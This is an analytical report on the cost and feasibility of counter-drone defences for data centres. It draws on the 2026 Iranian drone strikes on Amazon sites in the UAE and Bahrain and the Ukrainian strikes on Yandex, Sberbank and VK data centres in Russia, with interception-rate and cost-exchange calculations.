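# Low-cost counter-drone weapons and lasers for defending data centres

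## Attack drones, compute campuses and how defence is costed

Counter-drone defence uses sensors and weapons to find hostile uncrewed aircraft and stop them before they reach their targets. For years it was mostly a concern for armies, airfields and power grids. In 2026 it also became one for the owners of large data centres, after Iranian drones damaged Amazon facilities in the Gulf in March and Ukrainian drones struck data centres belonging to Russia's Yandex and Sberbank in October. Such drones cost tens of thousands of dollars each, while the missiles that armies have traditionally fired at them can cost millions. Governments and manufacturers have therefore turned to cheaper weapons: automatic guns, interceptor drones (small, fast drones that ram another drone or explode beside it), radio jamming, microwave weapons, and lasers such as Israel's Iron Beam. Whether placing these weapons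 around a single site could make it affordable to defend against dozens or hundreds of drones depends on what the drones can do, how little damage stops a data centre, and some fairly simple cost arithmetic.

### One-way attack drones

A one-way attack drone is an uncrewed aircraft that carries a warhead to a set target and destroys itself on impact. OSMP, an open-source catalogue of munitions, describes it as essentially a guided missile. Because the drone does not return, its builder can leave out landing gear and use an engine with a short life.

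The best-known model is the Iranian Shahed-136, which Russia builds as the Geran-2. According to *Shahed-131 and 136*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), it is about 3.5 metres long, weighs 200 kg and flies at roughly 180 km/h on a 50-horsepower piston engine that Iranian engineers copied from a German one. Estimates of its range run from 1,000 to 2,500 km. The original warhead weighs 20 to 50 kg. Russia has since fitted heavier ones, and CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* describes a version with two warheads stacked in the fuselage that together weigh a little over 100 kg. By comparison, a Russian Iskander-K cruise missile carries a 480 kg warhead, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's interceptor tech outpaced by Russia's jet-powered Geran-5 drones* (2026).

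The first Gerans used satellite navigation to follow a route that their crews had programmed before launch. When the signal failed, an inertial unit, which estimates position from the drone's own movements, limited how far it strayed. Defenders attacked the satellite link with jamming (drowning the signal in noise) and spoofing (sending false signals). Russia responded with antennas that cancel interference from several directions at once. CSIS explains that a four-element antenna can resist three sources of interference and an eight-element antenna can resist seven; by the end of 2025 some Gerans carried sixteen elements. Radio modems now let operators steer many of the drones in flight. In October 2026 Ukrainian military intelligence reported an optical system that matches the ground below against stored images. Delo.ua's *Мільярди на повітряний терор* (2026) points out that this makes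 electronic defence harder but does not make the drone immune to it.

The biggest change in attack drones in 2026 was their speed. Russia's jet-powered Geran-4 reaches about 500 km/h. The Geran-5, also a jet, looks more like a small cruise missile and reaches up to 600 km/h, according to UNITED24 Media's *Geran-5*, with a warhead of about 90 kg. By August, Russia was building some 3,000 of the two jet models a month, compared with 2,800 Geran-2s, according to Ukrainian military intelligence cited in UNN's *Production of jet-powered "Shaheds" in Russia* (2026). Ukraine's president said in late September that his forces were shooting down only 57% of the jets. The Ukrainian air force claims 95% for other drones, according to CNA's *Russia’s new jet‑powered drones mark latest evolution in air war above Ukraine*. Both figures come from a party to the war, but Kyiv has no obvious reason to understate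 its success against the jets. The first jet-engined Shahed was an Iranian design, so a site in the Gulf cannot plan only for slow drones.

### What a drone costs

Published prices for a piston-engined Shahed run from about $20,000 to more than $100,000, partly because they cover different things. The highest are contract prices. TWZ's *What Does A Shahed-136 Really Cost?* examines documents that hackers claimed to have taken from an Iranian front company, though TWZ could not authenticate them. In the documents, Iran first asks Russia for $375,000 a drone and settles for $193,000 each on an order of 6,000. If the documents are genuine, those prices also paid for technology, equipment and software, and they project a cost of about $48,800 a drone once Russia makes the drones itself. Dividing the whole $1.75 billion deal by 6,000 drones gives about $292,000, which is misleading for the same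 reason.

A low figure such as $20,000 would leave very little for the airframe, electronics and warhead once the engine is paid for. The German engine that Iran copied sells for $12,000 to $17,000 on the open market, and TWZ found a Chinese company advertising a copy for $13,580. However, CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia’s Drone Strikes* cites a downed Shahed whose engine lacked even a starter or a flywheel as a sign that mass production had made the lowest estimates realistic. It still used $35,000 for its own calculations, halfway between the lowest estimate and the commonly cited $50,000. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian electronic warfare specialist, estimates that the Russian version costs $40,000 to $45,000, with the engine, anti-jamming antenna and electronics making up nearly half, according to *Скільки коштує «Шахед»* (Шевченко, 2026).

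Iran may well pay more per drone than Russia does. Analysts at the Ukrainian outlet Defence Express argue, in UNIAN's *Точно не 30-50 тысяч долларов*, that Iran has probably never matched Russia's scale of production and so is unlikely to build a Shahed-136 for less than $70,000, though they admit this is conjecture. At the top of the range, UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Interceptor Drones Now Account for 30% of Air Defense Kills* (2026) puts the drone's cost at "upwards of $100,000" with no breakdown. That would be high for a Geran-2 but is about right for the jet-powered models. The Kyiv Independent reports roughly $115,000 for a Geran-5, including $40,000 for the imported engine.

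Decoys lower the average cost per drone. Russia mixes its armed drones with cheap imitations meant to draw fire. A complete decoy probably costs a few thousand dollars, and a Ukrainian air force spokesman said in 2025 that decoys might make up almost half of the drones launched, according to the Kyiv Independent's *How much does a Russian drone attack on Ukraine cost?* (2025). A raid of 100 drones, half of them decoys at $3,000 and half Geran-2s at $50,000, would cost the attacker about $2.65 million, or $26,500 per drone, and the defender may have to shoot at all 100.

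### Why a small warhead can stop a compute campus

A compute campus is a fixed site of one or more large data centres with its own power and cooling plant. The research group Epoch AI similarly defines an AI data centre as one or more buildings, roughly within 10 km of each other, with a common owner or operator and hardware specialised for AI. The buildings contain halls of computers, and the transformers, switchgear, backup generators, pumps and cooling units around the halls keep the computers running. On modern AI sites, the cooling units extend outside the buildings because the computers give off so much heat.

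A drone with a 50 kg warhead will not flatten a site of this size, but it can stop the computing by damaging the systems the computers depend on. After the March strikes, Amazon reported structural damage, disrupted power and, in some cases, further water damage from fighting the fires (Fortune, 2026). Even in peacetime, power problems remain the top cause of serious data centre outages, according to the Uptime Institute's *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (2026). Cooling leaves even less margin, because a brief interruption can force specialised AI chips to slow down or shut off, as Robb (2026) notes in *Data Center Outages Are Less Frequent but More Expensive, Uptime Finds*. Smoke leaves a residue that corrodes electronics, so an operator may have to switch off, inspect and clean equipment that the fire never reached. Backup generators help when the grid fails, but not with soot or standing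 water in a hall.

The defender therefore has to protect the whole site. FacilitiesNet's *Vulnerabilities Loom for Data Center Security* recommends giving the electrical and cooling plant the same attention as the main building, even though it covers only ordinary intruders. On a campus that spreads over several kilometres, a short-range weapon at one end may not reach a drone that approaches the other. Amazon's facility in Bahrain was damaged by a drone that landed nearby, so the defence has to destroy drones some way out rather than over the roof, and let very few through.

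### From detection to kill

Every engagement, whatever the weapon, goes through the same steps, and each of them takes time.

A defence must first detect the drone. Radar can pick up a drone tens of kilometres away, but the curve of the earth hides those that fly low. Over flat ground, a radar on a ten-metre mast cannot detect a drone flying at 100 metres until it is about 54 km away, and a small drone made largely of composite materials may go undetected for longer. Ukraine therefore adds other sensors. Meduza's *Putin claims that Ukraine has no ‘antidote’ to Russia’s new jet-powered drones* (2026) describes a network that combines radar with optical and infrared cameras and with microphones that pick out the distinctive noise of the piston engine.

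The defender then has to track the drone, measuring it repeatedly until its course and speed are known well enough to aim at it. Next, the defender has to identify the object, which may be an armed drone, a decoy, a friendly interceptor or, near a civilian site, a light aircraft. A mistake can mean shooting down a harmless aircraft or letting an armed drone through. A commander or a computer then assigns a weapon to the target, ideally so that two guns do not fire at one drone while another passes. After the weapon fires, a person or sensor checks the result. If the drone is still flying, a weapon has to be assigned again, with less time left.

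The position of the weapons determines how many times the defence can repeat this loop. Area defence protects a region or the approaches to it, as Ukraine's sensor network and interceptor crews do. Point defence protects a single site with weapons placed at or near it, and is the kind a campus owner could most plausibly buy. Most armed forces combine the two in layers, so drones that survive the long-range weapons then face shorter-range ones. A drone that gets through every layer is called a leaker.

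A defence is saturated when more drones arrive at once than it can engage in the time it has. Point defence is saturated soonest because its weapons can engage drones only over the last few kilometres of their approach. CSIS's *Drone Saturation*, a 2025 brief written with military bases in mind, concluded that point defence of airfields, even combined with mobile anti-drone units, would not be enough against raids designed to saturate it.

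### Leakers and the engagement window

Two formulas turn this into numbers. Suppose N drones attack, the defence fires at each of them k times, and each shot has a chance p of destroying its target (the kill chance). The average number that get through is

**expected leakers = N(1 − p)^k**

President Zelensky has said that Ukraine's interceptor drones succeed 68% of the time on average. If each shot has that chance of a kill, the results for a raid of 100 drones are as follows.

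| Shots allowed per drone | Expected leakers | Chance that none gets through | Shots used, all fired at once | Shots used, checking after each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | under 1% | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 10.2 | under 1% | 200 | 132 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 4% | 300 | 142 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 35% | 400 | 146 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 71% | 500 | 147 |

The early shots destroy most of the drones, but a site that can tolerate almost no hits needs the later ones too. In the last two columns, a crew that checks whether each shot worked and fires again only at the survivors needs about 146 shots, while a crew that fires all four shots at once needs 400.

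Waiting takes time, though, and here the drone's speed comes in. The engagement window is the time a drone spends within a weapon's reach, so for a drone that flies straight towards the weapon

**targets one weapon can engage = (range ÷ drone speed) ÷ time needed per target**

A drone flying at 180 km/h crosses 5 km in 100 seconds. A weapon with a 5 km range that needs 10 seconds per target can engage ten such drones before the first wave reaches it. At 450 km/h the drones cross the same distance in 40 seconds, and the weapon can engage four. A Geran-5 at 600 km/h takes 30 seconds, which is enough time to engage three.

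These are upper limits, because they assume that every shot hits. If the 10 seconds cover one shot and its check, and the crew fires up to four shots per drone with a 68% kill chance each, each drone takes about 14.6 seconds on average. One weapon can then engage about seven slow drones instead of ten, and fewer than three fast ones instead of four. If 100 drones arrive together and every weapon can reach every drone, the defence needs about 15 weapons at 180 km/h and 37 at 450 km/h. The defender must therefore buy more weapons to stop faster drones, even if each shot costs the same and works equally well.

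Timing matters just as much. If the 100 drones arrive evenly over an hour, one comes every 36 seconds, and a single weapon could in principle keep up with the slow ones. Whether a raid will saturate a defence therefore depends on how closely the drones arrive as well as how many there are.

Both formulas also treat shots as independent, but one cause can make them all fail. If fog blocks a laser or a new antenna defeats a jammer, the second and third shots are no more likely to work than the first, and far more drones get through than the formulas predict.

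### The cost-exchange ratio and what it leaves out

Public discussion of drone defence usually focuses on the cost-exchange ratio, which is what the defender spends to destroy a drone divided by what the attacker spent on it. Just Security's *How Ukraine Became a Drone Superpower* (2026) gives the standard comparison. A Patriot missile costs more than $3 million and Ukraine's Sting interceptor drone about $2,500, while a Shahed attack drone costs up to $50,000. A defender using a Patriot spends at least 60 times as much as the attacker. At a kill chance of 68%, the Sting costs about $3,700 per kill, or 7% of the price of a $50,000 Shahed.

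The usual estimates of the drone's price are unscientific, as Phenomenal World (2026) argues in questioning comparisons of this kind, but this makes little difference here. A Patriot interceptor costs 150 times as much as a $20,000 drone and 26 times as much as a $115,000 one, while a Sting costs less than one-fifth as much as the drone across that range. The drone's price would matter for a weapon whose shots cost about as much as the drone.

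A more serious problem is that the ratio omits fixed cost, the money spent on weapons, sensors and crews before the first shot. Delo.ua argues that a real calculation for Ukraine's own interceptors has to include detection, guidance, operator training, ground equipment, maintenance and failed attempts, and that what matters to the state is the cost of successfully protecting a site. For a single campus, fixed cost may be most of the bill. Suppose, for illustration, that a defence costs $10 million a year to keep ready, whether or not there is a raid. In a year with one raid of 50 drones, that comes to $200,000 per drone before anyone fires.

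The ratio also omits the value of what the weapon protects. *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Jones, 2026) reports a bunker developer's estimate that an underground concrete shelter the size of an average data centre might cost $200 million, before energy, cooling or servers. If the same raid of 50 drones would do $1 billion of damage to an undefended campus, or $20 million per drone, spending $3 million on a missile to stop one of them is worthwhile despite the poor ratio. A $2,500 interceptor has a better ratio but is a poor buy if it misses.

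The sensible comparison for an owner is between the cost of the defence and the losses it is expected to prevent. If the $10 million defence would stop nine-tenths of that $1 billion of damage, it pays for itself when the chance of such a raid is above roughly 1.1% a year. That threshold is low for a campus within range of a hostile state at war, but it may be high for one in a country at peace. A lower price per shot would do little to change that.

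The cost-exchange ratio does matter in a long war, in which each side tries to exhaust the other, but stockpiles and production capacity may matter more. Just Security notes that Lockheed Martin built about 600 of the most advanced Patriot missiles in 2025, while Ukraine fired some 700 in four winter months. Angelica Evans, an analyst at the Institute for the Study of War, told the Kyiv Independent that comparing Russia's launches with its production is more useful than estimating what its raids cost. Unlike a state, the owner of a single campus has no war economy to manage and mainly needs to know what it costs to keep the site running.

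A site's defenders need to know four things about each weapon. The first is its cost per kill, which is the price of a shot divided by its chance of a kill, so a $1,000 shot that works one time in four costs $4,000 per kill. The second is its fixed cost, including the sensors and the crew. The third is how many targets it can engage per minute, which, together with the drones' speed, determines when a raid will saturate it and how many copies the site must buy. The fourth is what defeats it, such as cloud, a faster drone, a better antenna or an empty magazine, because a kill chance measured on a clear night against a Geran-2 may not hold in an actual raid.

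## The Iranian strikes on Amazon data centres, March 2026

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran responded by firing missiles and drones at Israel and at Gulf states that host American forces. By the morning of 2 March Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing arm, had lost the use of two sites in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. If Iran meant to hit the sites, the strikes were probably the first deliberate air attacks on data centres in any war, according to *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026).

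### Damage and outages

AWS divides each of its regions into availability zones, which are clusters of one or more data centres, so that a fire or power cut in one zone leaves the others running. The UAE region has three. The fullest account of what happened there is AWS's log of notices to customers, *Elevated API issues and Launch Failures* (2026). At about 4:30 p.m. local time on 1 March, unidentified objects struck a data centre in one zone and started a fire. The fire department shut off the mains power and the backup generators while it fought the fire. At about 10 a.m. on 2 March, a second UAE zone lost power, and a zone in Bahrain failed within minutes of it.

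Amazon at first described the later failures only as power problems. At the end of 2 March it confirmed that drones had directly struck two of its UAE facilities and that a drone strike nearby had damaged a third, in Bahrain. It did not say whose drones they were, what model, or how many had hit. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary by two analysts at the London defence think tank RUSI, identifies them as Shaheds. It also puts both UAE strikes before sunrise on 1 March, which conflicts with the times in Amazon's log.

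Amazon's estimates of the repair time kept growing. On 1 March it expected to need several hours. A day later it expected at least a day, because crews had to repair the buildings, power supply and cooling and make sure the sites were safe to enter. On 30 April it told customers that the work would take several months; its status page then listed 37 UAE services as disrupted, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). On 15 September it concluded that it could not restore data and machines that existed only in the first UAE zone, or anything that existed only in Bahrain. In mid-November the status page still listed both regions as disrupted.

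Losing the second UAE zone did far more harm than losing the first. Amazon built its main storage service to survive the loss of one zone, and the service worked normally through the first night. Once the second zone was down, customers' attempts to store and retrieve data often failed. Machines in the third zone kept running, but for a time nobody could start new ones anywhere in the region. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that standard recovery plans did not work because they assume that only one zone fails at a time. Kahn reported outages at banks, payment services and delivery apps across the region.

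### Iran's explanation and the later attacks

The Fars news agency wrote on Telegram that Iran had deliberately targeted the Bahrain facility to find out what part such centres played in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. Kahn reported that Amazon declined to comment on this. DefenseScoop's *Commercial data centers emerge as targets in modern warfare* reports that an AWS spokesperson did not directly answer whether the three sites had handled American government or military work. Sean Gorman, a US Air Force contractor, told DefenseScoop that AWS keeps sensitive government operations in the United States, though contractors' data might have been in the Gulf. Nobody has shown publicly that the strikes affected any military system.

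RUSI's analysts thought it highly likely that Iran had aimed at the UAE sites, because its other strikes in the Gulf had been fairly precise and a data centre is a large target. They doubted that Iran knew whether Israel or the United States used these buildings. They thought the strikes would have made sense to Iran anyway, since they damaged the Gulf's reputation as a safe place to invest, disrupted daily life and used up the defenders' missiles.

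The strikes on the data centres may not have been deliberate. AFP's *Drones hit Amazon data centers, facility in Gulf amid US-Israel-Iran war* (2026) noted that stray weapons and collateral damage hit several Gulf cities in the same days. Fars also made its claim about the only one of the three sites that no drone struck directly. Still, two direct hits on one company's buildings in less than a day seem unlikely to have been accidental.

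After the first strikes, the Revolutionary Guards published a notice in March naming 18 American technology and AI companies, including Microsoft, Oracle, Intel and Cisco, whose operations in the region they considered lawful targets (财联社, *中东战火波及AI基建 阿联酋据称拟重新规划数据中心版图*, 2026). They repeated the threat against American companies on 31 March, and the next day a strike damaged Amazon's operations in Bahrain. The evidence for that strike is weaker than for the first ones. It rests on one person who spoke to the Financial Times (Pattanaik, *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say*, 2026) and on Bahrain's interior ministry, which confirmed a fire at a company's premises after an Iranian attack but did not name the company. Business Today's *Iran strike damages Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain* (2026) cites the Financial Times as reporting that the strike hit the headquarters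 of Batelco, the telecommunications company that manages AWS systems there. The Revolutionary Guards claimed an attack on an AWS building in Bahrain (Hindustan Times, *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone*).

Amazon recorded in its log that a second Bahrain zone failed in April and that the whole region then became unavailable, but it did not give the cause. According to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, Iran's armed forces released a video later that month threatening Stargate UAE, a $30 billion computing cluster under construction in Abu Dhabi. The video included a map that purported to show the cluster's location.

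### How many drones got through

The UAE's defence ministry published running totals during the first days of the war. Virgin Radio Dubai reported an early one, and the state news agency WAM and the newspaper Aletihad reported those for 2 and 9 March.

| Running total | Drones detected | Intercepted | Fell in the UAE | Share not intercepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early count | 209 | 195 | 14 | 6.7% |
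| 2 March | 689 | 645 | 44 | 6.4% |
| 9 March | 1,440 | 1,359 | 81 | 5.6% |

These are a government's figures for its own wartime performance, but they are more believable because the ministry admitted to dozens of failures. They are an imperfect measure of damage. Some drones that fell in the country may have landed in empty desert without hitting anything, and debris from interceptions damaged civilian facilities.

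If one drone struck each site, two drones were enough to disable two of Amazon's three UAE zones. That would be two of the 44 drones that had fallen by 2 March, and 0.3% of all those Iran had sent at the country. The UAE's defences did much better against ballistic missiles. Of the 253 they had detected by 9 March, two landed in the country, or 0.8%, while the rate for drones was seven times as high.

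After that, the bulletins no longer gave the number of drones that fell. *Iran conflict 2026* (Barton, 2026) reports that the UAE had "engaged" 1,977 drones by 31 March, and later WAM bulletins raised the total to 2,141, but an engaged drone was not necessarily shot down. The highest total, 2,191, comes from the Bahraini outlet GDN Online, which describes them all as intercepted. If the early March interception rate held, about 120 of those 2,191 got through. Bahrain's military reported destroying 523 drones, according to GDN Online, but an interception rate can't be calculated from that total without the number launched.

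A national interception rate of 94% can still leave a single site exposed. If Iran had aimed 100 drones at one campus and the country's defences had stopped them at the early March rate, between five and six would have reached it on average. The chance that none did would have been about 0.3%.

With the same numbers, a cheap second layer of weapons at the campus might cut the expected number of hits to about 0.2 and raise the chance of no hits to 83%. This assumes that the weapons could fire up to three times at each drone that reached them, with the 68% kill chance of Ukraine's interceptor drones. The crew would need only about eight shots, because the national defence would already have reduced the number of drones. As before, the calculation assumes staggered arrivals and independent shots.

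### The cost of the interceptions

The ministry's bulletins counted drones but did not show which weapons destroyed them. The UAE entered the war with Patriot batteries, Russian-made Pantsir vehicles that carry both guns and short-range missiles, and fighter aircraft that can shoot drones down. The best available way to estimate the cost of the defence is therefore to calculate it at different prices per interception. The table does this for the 1,359 drones intercepted by 9 March. For Iran's costs, it assumes $70,000 for each of the 1,440 drones detected, the least that Defence Express's analysts thought an Iranian-built Shahed could cost. The total is about $101 million.

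| Average cost of destroying a drone | Total for 1,359 drones | Defender's spending for each $1 of Iran's |
|---|---|---|
| $3 million (one Patriot missile) | $4.1 billion | $40 |
| $500,000 (roughly a modern short-range air-to-air missile) | $680 million | $6.70 |
| $3,700 (a Ukrainian Sting, allowing for misses) | $5 million | $0.05 |

The first row cannot describe what happened, because using a Patriot on every drone would have consumed more than two years of Lockheed Martin's output in ten days. Cheaper weapons must have destroyed many of the drones. The second row may be closer, but that is a guess, and a real campaign would have used weapons at many different prices.

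The defenders may have worried more about running out of Patriots than about spending $500,000 a drone. Patriots are among the few weapons that can stop a ballistic missile, and the UAE faced 253 ballistic missiles in the same ten days. A crew that fires a Patriot at a Shahed has one fewer for the next missile and cannot quickly buy another. Iran could therefore gain from sending drones even when the defence shot nearly all of them down. A cheap weapon that stops drones also saves Patriots for missiles, so it is worth more to a country under missile attack than the difference in price suggests.

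### Why there were no cheap weapons at the sites

Amazon described no air defence at any of the three sites in its public notices. Kahn points out that data centre owners had long spent money on high fences, controlled entrances and cameras to keep out spies and saboteurs on the ground. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher at King's College London who had recently co-written a study of critical infrastructure, told him that "basically no one is thinking about these risks in a systematic way."

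Shooting down aircraft was the state's job, and the Gulf states had organised their air defence to protect whole countries. They had also marketed themselves to foreign companies as safe. A data centre owner who asked to put guns on the roof in 2025 would have been questioning that safety, the region's main attraction, and might not have had the legal right to fire them.

No one had a clear duty to protect the buildings. RUSI's analysts wrote after the strikes that governments still had to decide whether to require physical protection for foreign-owned data centres, and what the companies would owe in return. They also wrote that most states do not know in any detail which of their essential services depend on which data centres. Without that knowledge, a state cannot sensibly choose where to put a limited number of short-range weapons. Some reinforcements arrived after the war started. Britain,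 for example, sent its Rapid Sentry air defence system to Kuwait in March, according to Barton.

### What people proposed afterwards

From the first days, Amazon urged customers to restore their systems from backups elsewhere, suggesting the United States, Europe or the Asia-Pacific. Most customers in Bahrain had left before the second zone failed in April, as Reuters' *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* reported, but those who had kept the only copy of their data there lost it. Amazon said in September that it was replacing the damaged equipment in the UAE and would give an update on Bahrain in early 2027.

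RUSI's analysts saw this as a challenge to governments that want their data kept at home. Ukraine kept its digital public services running, and even expanded them, under Russian bombardment. Estonia keeps a "data embassy" abroad. Bahrain is a harder case because, according to DefenseScoop, it had moved about 85% of its government data into the AWS region there since 2019. Gorman warned that shifting the load abroad could also be hard if the few fibre routes connecting the Gulf to the rest of the world were damaged.

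Others suggested defending the sites with weapons. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at the US National Security Council under President Biden, said that if companies were going to double down on the Middle East, "maybe it means missile defense on data centers." The UAE seems to be trying both approaches. It had planned a single 5-gigawatt AI campus of 26 square kilometres in Abu Dhabi. In September, people familiar with the plans told Reuters that the project would probably become a network of sites across the country, and that the redesign included drone and missile interceptors and jamming equipment. They said officials were also considering putting some buildings underground. G42, the Abu Dhabi company leading the project, said that work was going ahead as planned and that it kept the details under review. Reuters could not establish how close the authorities were to a final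 plan.

Spreading capacity across several sites makes more sense for an ordinary cloud service than for an AI campus. A bank can copy its records to Frankfurt, and the copy is as good as the original. Most of an AI cluster's value is in the chips and the power and cooling that serve them, so a second cluster costs about as much as the first. Splitting a campus would still limit what one raid can destroy and make each site easier to cover. A weapon with a 5 km range in the middle of a square 26-square-kilometre campus reaches only about 2.5 km past the fence on each side, which a Shahed crosses in 50 seconds.

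But each site then needs its own sensors, weapons and crew. At the illustrative $10 million a year per site, defending five sites would cost $50 million a year. That is only about one six-hundredth of the price of a $30 billion cluster, but it is a very large sum for the owner of an ordinary data centre.

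## The Ukrainian strikes on Yandex and Sberbank data centres, October 2026

Seven months after the strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf, Ukrainian drones hit five Russian data centres in eleven nights. Three belonged to Yandex, which runs Russia's main search engine, a taxi service and a large cloud business. The others belonged to the state-owned bank Sberbank and to VK, which owns the country's biggest social network. Somebody shot at the drones at Yandex, but nobody has described any weapons at the Amazon sites, so the strikes in Russia come closer to a test of point defence at a data centre. They also pushed Russian officials and owners towards hardening, the main alternative to weapons, which means physical protection such as nets, cages, concrete or burial.

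### Five strikes in eleven nights

By then Russia had been attacking Ukrainian data centres for two weeks. Since 23 September it had damaged or destroyed facilities belonging to at least eight companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's Yandex data centers housing two top supercomputers*. The Russian defence ministry usually said the buildings processed intelligence for Ukraine's army or supplied it with fast internet. The Russian technology site CNews reported that the ministry gave the same reason for a strike on a data centre in Dnipro on 2 December. President Zelensky described Ukraine's strikes as a response in kind, according to UNN's *After "Yandex" — "Sberbank"*.

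Russian companies had some warning. Ukrainian drones had been setting fire to online retailers' warehouses since July. According to UA.News' *The son of an FSB general makes a living* (2026), the BBC found that people in the industry had thought attacks on data centres were inevitable since late summer, and that Yandex had regularly practised shutting down sites and rerouting their traffic.

The table lists what each owner confirmed alongside what others have reported. Most of the dates and sizes come from Kommersant's *Цели обработки данных* (2026), the fullest account of the five strikes.

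| Site | Night of the attack | Size | Confirmed by the owner | Reported by others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sasovo (Yandex) | 7–8 October | about 12 MW | Fire; site stopped completely | One wing burned down |
| Kaluga (Yandex) | 8 or 9 October | 63 MW | Part of the equipment disabled | Significant damage |
| Vladimir (Yandex) | 10–11 October | about 40 MW | Site stopped completely | Five of nine buildings damaged |
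| Balakovo (Sberbank, unfinished) | 13–14 October | up to 82 MW when complete | Attack; services normal | Damage to the data centre building |
| Near St Petersburg (VK) | 17–18 October | over 20,000 servers | Attack; services normal | Damage to transformers, a warehouse and the roof of the main building |

Kommersant estimates that Yandex lost about 115 MW, roughly 6% of Russia's data centre capacity. The estimate includes the full capacity of the Kaluga data centre, although some of its equipment survived.

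Yandex coped well enough with the loss of its Sasovo site, moving its cloud customers' load elsewhere within hours. After the Vladimir strike, it put its cloud platform into emergency mode, said what remained was unstable and advised customers to use their other recovery plans. Russia's commercial courts postponed hearings for at least a week because they could not open documents in their electronic filing system, according to 24 Kanal's *Удар по серцевині цифрової Росії*. Amazon's storage service in the UAE had also failed only after it lost a second site.

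VK and Sberbank both said their services were working normally, but the internet monitor NetBlocks recorded a fall in VK's network connectivity to 56% of normal, according to Mediasat's *Ukrainian drones strike VK data center in Russia's Leningrad region* (2026). Users also reported trouble with Sberbank's services, but its data centre was still under construction and only some blocks were in use.

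### What the sources dispute

Accounts differ on the date of the Kaluga strike. Yandex said in a statement, quoted in ComNews' *Хоть под землю провались* (2026), that it happened on the morning of 8 October, a few hours after the Sasovo strike. Kommersant and most others say 9 October. According to Benson (2026), in *Ukraine's Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained*, Yandex announced both strikes that day, so many reports may have confused the announcement with the attack. UA.News' *Drone strikes could have disabled all three of Yandex's supercomputers* reverses the order and puts the Sasovo strike on 9 October. This is almost certainly wrong, because Yandex's cloud service reported a power failure at Sasovo in the early hours of 8 October.

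Ukraine's intended target on the first night is also uncertain. The Sasovo data centre occupies part of the grounds of Sasta, a machine-tool manufacturer that supplies the defence industry and has been under British sanctions since 2024. The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack* could not establish whether Ukraine was aiming at the data centre, the factory or both. Two more strikes on Yandex within four days make it less likely that the data centre was hit by accident. But drones also hit a steel mill at Balakovo and an electrical substation beside the VK site, so some of the drones in those raids may have had other targets.

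It is unclear whether Yandex's three supercomputers, two at Sasovo and one at Vladimir, survived. Yandex trained its AI models on them, and a source told Kommersant that they provided 73% of Russia's supercomputing power. Fire Point, the Ukrainian company that makes some of the drones, said that all three were out of service, and the Russian outlet T-Invariant reported that they might be. Yandex has refused to say, and Centrum.cz's *Úder dronů na ruská datová centra* notes that nobody has independently confirmed the claim. Satellite images show that the wing housing the Sasovo data centre burned down, so the two machines there were probably destroyed. The evidence that the Vladimir machine was destroyed is weaker, since four of the nine buildings there appear undamaged.

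If all three data centres are lost, Kommersant's source expects rebuilding them to cost several hundred billion roubles (several billion dollars at October's rate of about 85 to the dollar). Roman Chustuzian, an investment director at the Russian firm Kama Flow, told the newspaper that replacing them under sanctions could take two years.

Nobody has published how many drones attacked any of the five sites. The Russian defence ministry gave only the number it said it had destroyed nationwide, which was 902 on the night of the Balakovo strike and 1,015 on the night of the VK strike, according to Cybernews' *Ukrainian drones hit VK data center and Ozon warehouse near St. Petersburg*. On the night of the Sasovo strike, the regional governor reported that defenders had shot down two drones over his region, according to Kommersant. Either a small raid was enough to burn the building or the defenders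 missed most of a larger one. Fire Point said that its FP-1, a long-range one-way attack drone, hit the VK site, and the Belarusian site Charter97 relayed reports of the same model over Balakovo.

### The guns at Yandex

Videos of the attacks show small-arms fire aimed at the drones, probably from mobile teams or automatic turrets, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian drones are hitting Russia's biggest data centers* (2026). Meduza concludes that Russia lacks the resources for layered drone defence anywhere except Moscow, and that weapons at a single factory, warehouse or data centre cannot repel a massed strike. None of the three Yandex sites was in the Moscow region. The Romanian broadcaster Digi24, retelling Meduza's analysis, reports that Russia still relies mainly on two short-range air defence systems, Tor and Pantsir. Russia has too few of them to cover the country, so the army has concentrated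 them around the capital.

Moscow's defences seem to stop far more. On the night of the Balakovo strike, 493 drones flew towards the Moscow region, according to figures from the city's mayor that Kommersant reported. Air defence stopped most of them a long way out and shot down 180 on the approach to the city. But on 16 and 18 June, drones got through these layered defences and knocked out both primary distillation units at the Moscow oil refinery, according to Meduza's *Why are Moscow's air defenses struggling to stop drone attacks?* (2026). Digi24 reports that Ukraine gets through by saturating the defences with a single concentrated wave. Ukraine has likewise given priority to defending Kyiv, and Russia still hit several data centres there in September, though some of those attacks involved missiles.

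In July, Russia's defence minister, Andrei Belousov, said that a layered system able to counter drones across the whole country would be complete by November, according to Meduza's *How drones came to decide the war in Ukraine* (2026). Drones hit all five data centres in the month before that deadline.

Meduza's claim about single sites is harder to accept, because the evidence comes from a weak defence. Machine guns reach a kilometre or two at best. A drone flying at 180 km/h covers a kilometre in 20 seconds, so a gunner aiming by eye at night has that long to find it, judge its speed and hit something vital. Radar-directed cannon do this much better, but nobody has reported any at the Yandex sites.

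The whole Russian commercial sector bought only $5.32 million (441 million roubles) of counter-drone equipment in the first half of 2026, according to the Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *The kremlin's Inability Is Forcing russian Businesses to Develop Their Own Drone* (2026). Much of the demand was for detectors and jamming equipment. Ukrainian intelligence has an interest in making Russian defences look weak, but even if the true figure were several times higher, it would still be small. People in the industry told Kommersant that full protection for one large data centre would cost at least hundreds of millions of roubles. At that price, the sector's total spending would have fully protected perhaps two sites.

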